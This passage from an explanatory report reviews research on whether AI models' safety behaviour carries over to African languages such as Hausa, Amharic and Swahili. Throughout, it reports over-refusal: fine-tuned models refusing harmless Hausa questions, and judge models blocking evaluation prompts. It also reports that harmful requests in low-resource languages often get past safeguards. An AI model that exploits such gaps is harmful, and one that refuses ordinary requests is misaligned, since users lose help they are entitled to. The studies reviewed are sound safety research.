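Where translation is good, perhaps including Amharic, it therefore weakens the case for local training data. Local test data is still needed, because only labelled posts in a language can show whether translation works there. Bell and colleagues could test Amharic only because Ethiopian researchers, several of whom later worked on AfriHate, had already published a labelled set. When funding for a language is limited, it may be better to pay for a few thousand carefully labelled test posts before a large training set.

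### Keeping people in the loop

The team asks people who use the data not to remove content automatically, and to have native or near-native speakers check a model's decisions, because the risk of false positives is high. The intended users are moderators, experts, researchers and social media users who understand the limits of hate-speech detection software. The team can't enforce these requests on a platform or a government that downloads the data.

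Tonneau and colleagues' results support the conditions and suggest how a classifier could work within them. The classifiers were bad at deciding which tweets were hateful but fairly good at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who start at the top find far more hate than if they read at random.

The number of human moderators a platform needs depends partly on how well its software ranks posts for review. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic required at least ten times as many for a similar effect, partly because it has more posts and partly because detection was worse. Better local data could reduce the number needed for Hausa or Amharic, but a platform would still have to hire people who read those languages.

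## Whether safety training in English protects speakers of African languages

Usually nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, so users depend on the model's safety training, which researchers have studied mostly in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. English dominated, and the gap between it and other languages grew over time. Even other languages with plenty of data got little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own.

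Muhammad co-wrote a narrower review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, which came out in August 2026. The team started with about 1,500 records, cut them to 242 with a filtering program and then to 70 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and kept 50 studies. Many of these are about South or Southeast Asian languages, and the review describes only three sets of tests for African languages.

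The studies generally find that safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages. The review traces this to the cycle mentioned earlier of sparse pretraining data and poor tests. If this is right, the model's proficiency in Hausa will limit how much adding safety examples in Hausa helps.

### How much of the English refusal signal carries over

Muhammad also co-wrote *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens inside the models. The researchers took a set of English requests that a model should decline, machine-translated them into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and had native speakers correct the results. The same speakers then wrote a localised version of each prompt, with the same intent but local phrasing and settings. Comparing the two versions shows whether the cultural setting causes problems beyond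 those caused by the language itself.

Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers. The team averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, *r*, is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The same subtraction in Hausa gives a second direction, *h*. The share of the English signal present in Hausa is (*h* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*) × 100, where 100 means all, 0 means none, and a negative number means that *h* points partly the opposite way.

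The main results cover four languages in three models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, although the share for Swahili was slightly negative in the other two models. For literal Hausa prompts, the share ranged from −1.6% to 1.0%.

Localising the prompts lowered the share in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by much more than three percentage points. By this measure, the language of a prompt mattered far more than its cultural setting.

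A low share doesn't prove that a model will answer harmful requests, because it might refuse in Hausa through some other internal pattern. The outputs are more direct evidence. Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent Swahili, so it evidently understood the request but didn't refuse. Many other replies were repetitive, in the wrong language or, in Amharic, garbled.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. The average was about 1%, and they conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in nearly 99% of cases. That conclusion is too strong, since a model can decline in many other ways. Garbled replies are also hard to classify, because they neither refuse nor help.

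### A model that seemed safe because its Hausa was poor

Garbled replies are central to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, the Hausa study that Muhammad co-wrote in October 2026. The team built a data set called HausaSafeLM by machine-translating 10,000 examples from an English collection, each with a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, fixing the grammar and level of formality, replacing Western settings with local ones, and restoring harmful meanings that the translation had softened. The other 7,000 remained uncorrected.

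The team used these examples to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the preferred replies. Some versions then went through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses both replies. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

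Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training widens the gap between the two replies, but the preferred reply doesn't have to become more likely. If its probability halves while that of the rejected reply falls to an eighth of its earlier value, the formula counts this as an improvement.

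The team tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts and used Google's Gemini to judge the replies. All figures are out of 100. In the last two columns, partly helpful or medium-quality replies get half credit.

| Version | Refusal rate | False refusal rate | Helpfulness, harmless prompts | Language quality, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hausa training | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
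| Fine-tuned on 3,000 corrected examples | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned on all 10,000 examples | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Before any Hausa training, the model looked safe, with a perfect refusal rate, because it could barely write Hausa. It often just repeated words from the prompt, and Gemini rated 96.2% of its replies to harmful prompts as low quality.

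This weakness produced a perfect score because Gemini could label a reply only as safe or unsafe, and nonsense counts as safe. In its notes on sample replies, the team wrote "no refusal" beside several from versions of the model with a refusal rate of 100%. The refusal rate therefore measures how often the model produced nothing harmful, whether or not it refused.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) got very different results from the same model in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which used a judge to determine whether it had actually refused. The model's refusal rate was 22.9% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic, where it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. The languages and prompts differ from those in the Hausa study, but the difference in how refusals were counted probably explains much of the gap.

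Fine-tuning taught the model to write refusals in readable Hausa, but also made it refuse many harmless questions. DPO then seems to have largely undone the fine-tuning, because the scores in the table after DPO are almost the same as before any Hausa training, and the sample replies are just as incoherent. This is a simpler explanation than the team's conclusion that DPO taught the model more precisely when to refuse.

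### What the Hausa study shows about data

With ordinary fine-tuning, adding the uncorrected translations cut false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and raised the quality score from 23.8 to 35.0. This complicates the call for data made by native speakers, since machine translation costs very little. However, the larger set had more than three times as many examples and a lower average quality, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of quality. Training on 3,000 uncorrected examples would have given a fairer comparison with the 3,000 corrected ones.

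Better data can also make up for having less of it. The 2026 review describes a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The Hausa study didn't test data written by native speakers, because even its corrected examples were originally in English. One test prompt still mentioned Bath & Body Works, an American chain of shops.

The AI judge is another weakness. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa millet dish, one fine-tuned version replied in fluent Hausa that *dahu* was an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini, the judge, rated the answer high quality and helpful, though a Hausa speaker who knew the dish would have caught the mistake.

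The two scores for harmless prompts also seem inconsistent. Gemini graded each reply as helpful, partial or refused. If only 9.6% were refused, the helpfulness score should be at least 45, even if every other reply was only partly helpful, but the reported score is 25.6. Perhaps the false refusal rate leaves out some useless replies that Gemini graded as refused. Either way, no version was much use to someone asking an ordinary question in Hausa.

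### Stronger models do much better

The Hausa study tested one 7-billion-parameter model, first released in 2024. *AfriGuard*, which came out in October 2026 and doesn't list Muhammad among its authors, tests newer and larger models. It has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Yorùbá. Half are harmful requests, and the other half are harmless requests about the same situations. An AI model drafted the prompts in English for particular countries, and native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations.

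The AfriGuard team scored safety and language quality separately, so a garbled reply couldn't pass as a good refusal. They call such a reply "incidental non-assistance", and found it often in African languages. These are some of their scores out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
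| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 92 in African languages and 98 in English across safety, language quality and cultural understanding. Its safety score was only two points lower in African languages, while its language quality score was 13 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score was 44 points lower. The claim that English safety training fails in African languages is therefore much too broad for the best models, but it still fits small open ones, which matter because anyone can download them and run them cheaply.

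The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so it may have been biased towards the OpenAI model it was judging. The team chose it partly because other judges blocked too many of the prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, failed to judge 5% of the harmful prompts in English and 36% in African languages. Human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yorùbá. This agreement makes a large error less likely, but the reviewers didn't check the other seven languages.

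AfriGuard also reports more encouraging results from fine-tuning than the Hausa study, though they depend heavily on the training format. Training a small African-adapted model on plain pairs of prompts and replies raised its safety score from 50.5 to 73.9 and its language quality score from 39.4 to 55.0, but lowered its cultural understanding score from 58.2 to 47.8. Training the model to also label each request before replying left all three scores lower than before any fine-tuning.

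### Is the refusal signal missing or just weak?

Some researchers think models already have most of what they need to refuse in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the refusal direction from English and tested it in 13 other languages. Changing a model's activity along that direction changed how often it refused in those languages too. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. This suggests models represent refusal similarly across languages, so safety training in one language could protect speakers of another.

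Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test on one model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model rarely refused harmful requests in Bashkir or Tajik, and refusal directions taken from those two languages had little effect in any language. Strengthening the English direction roughly halved the harmful answers in both. The English direction can help, but it doesn't give these languages the same protection that English has.

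Aziz and colleagues argue that the main problem is calibration. Across three small models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in well-resourced languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Inside the models, harmful requests in those six languages still usually scored higher than harmless ones on a measure of harmfulness. But they scored lower than harmful requests in well-resourced languages, so fewer reached the level at which a model refuses.

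To correct this, the team trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity in ten well-resourced languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each new language. When the classifier flagged a request, the system strengthened the refusal signal. The average refusal rate rose to 67.2%, while false refusals rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Volunteers could write 64 examples in a day or two, so extending the method to many languages would take little effort. Even so, Qwen2.5 refused only 32.2% of harmful requests in Amharic, up from 4.4%. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

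The harmless examples in that study were easy to tell from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, the way a question about how to kill a frozen computer program can. They used the same measure as Meta's translation test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With easy examples, Qwen2.5 scored 0.99 in Swahili and 0.98 in Amharic. With hard ones, it fell to 0.79 and 0.56, while English stayed above 0.99. Poor machine translation may explain part of the drop in Amharic, but languages with similar translation quality had very different results. For Amharic at least, the model seems unable to reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which a new threshold can't fix.

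Oppong and colleagues' results also count against a fully shared refusal signal, since Qwen2.5 showed almost none of the English signal even on literal prompts in Swahili and Amharic. This is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' findings for the same languages and a similar model. The two teams built their directions from different languages and prompts and chose the layers differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence that some usable signal exists, because they strengthened it and the models refused more often, while Oppong and colleagues only observed the models.

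The models' internal representations of the localised prompts were almost the same as those of the literal translations, with a similarity of at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. A correction adjusted on translated examples might therefore also work on requests phrased the way local people would phrase them. Oppong and colleagues didn't try any corrections, so this still needs testing.

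### Who writes the tests and defines harm

Muhammad and his co-authors want safety data written in African languages from the start and evaluations by native speakers. Their review also calls for African language communities to help define safety standards. The Hausa study dropped four of the 19 harm categories in the English data, including privacy violations, as Western concerns or unimportant in the Hausa context. AfriGuard, which was developed in consultation with two specialists in African AI governance, kept privacy as a category for all ten languages, including Hausa. Privacy violations can be dangerous. Facebook users published Meareg Amare's address before he was murdered in Ethiopia.

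*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) involved communities to some extent. Its test builds on questions from 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. Google had collected the questions through its Amplify Initiative, which gathers local data for AI. The experts drew on local knowledge that an outsider might lack, such as a belief among some young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. The first author, Tassallah Abdullahi, also worked with Muhammad on the review and on the study of localised prompts.

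OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages. One native speaker in each of four languages checked 20 samples, and an automatic score filtered the rest. Guard models and general language models then had to identify the conversations that broke the rules. The best system on the fully translated test, DeepSeek-3.1, had an F1 score of 98.4 in English and 80.6 in the African languages. Some of that drop may come from translation errors.

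The experts therefore chose the test's topics, while GPT-5 defined acceptable behaviour. The next version could follow the review's recommendation more fully by asking the experts to write or approve the rules themselves, in their own languages.
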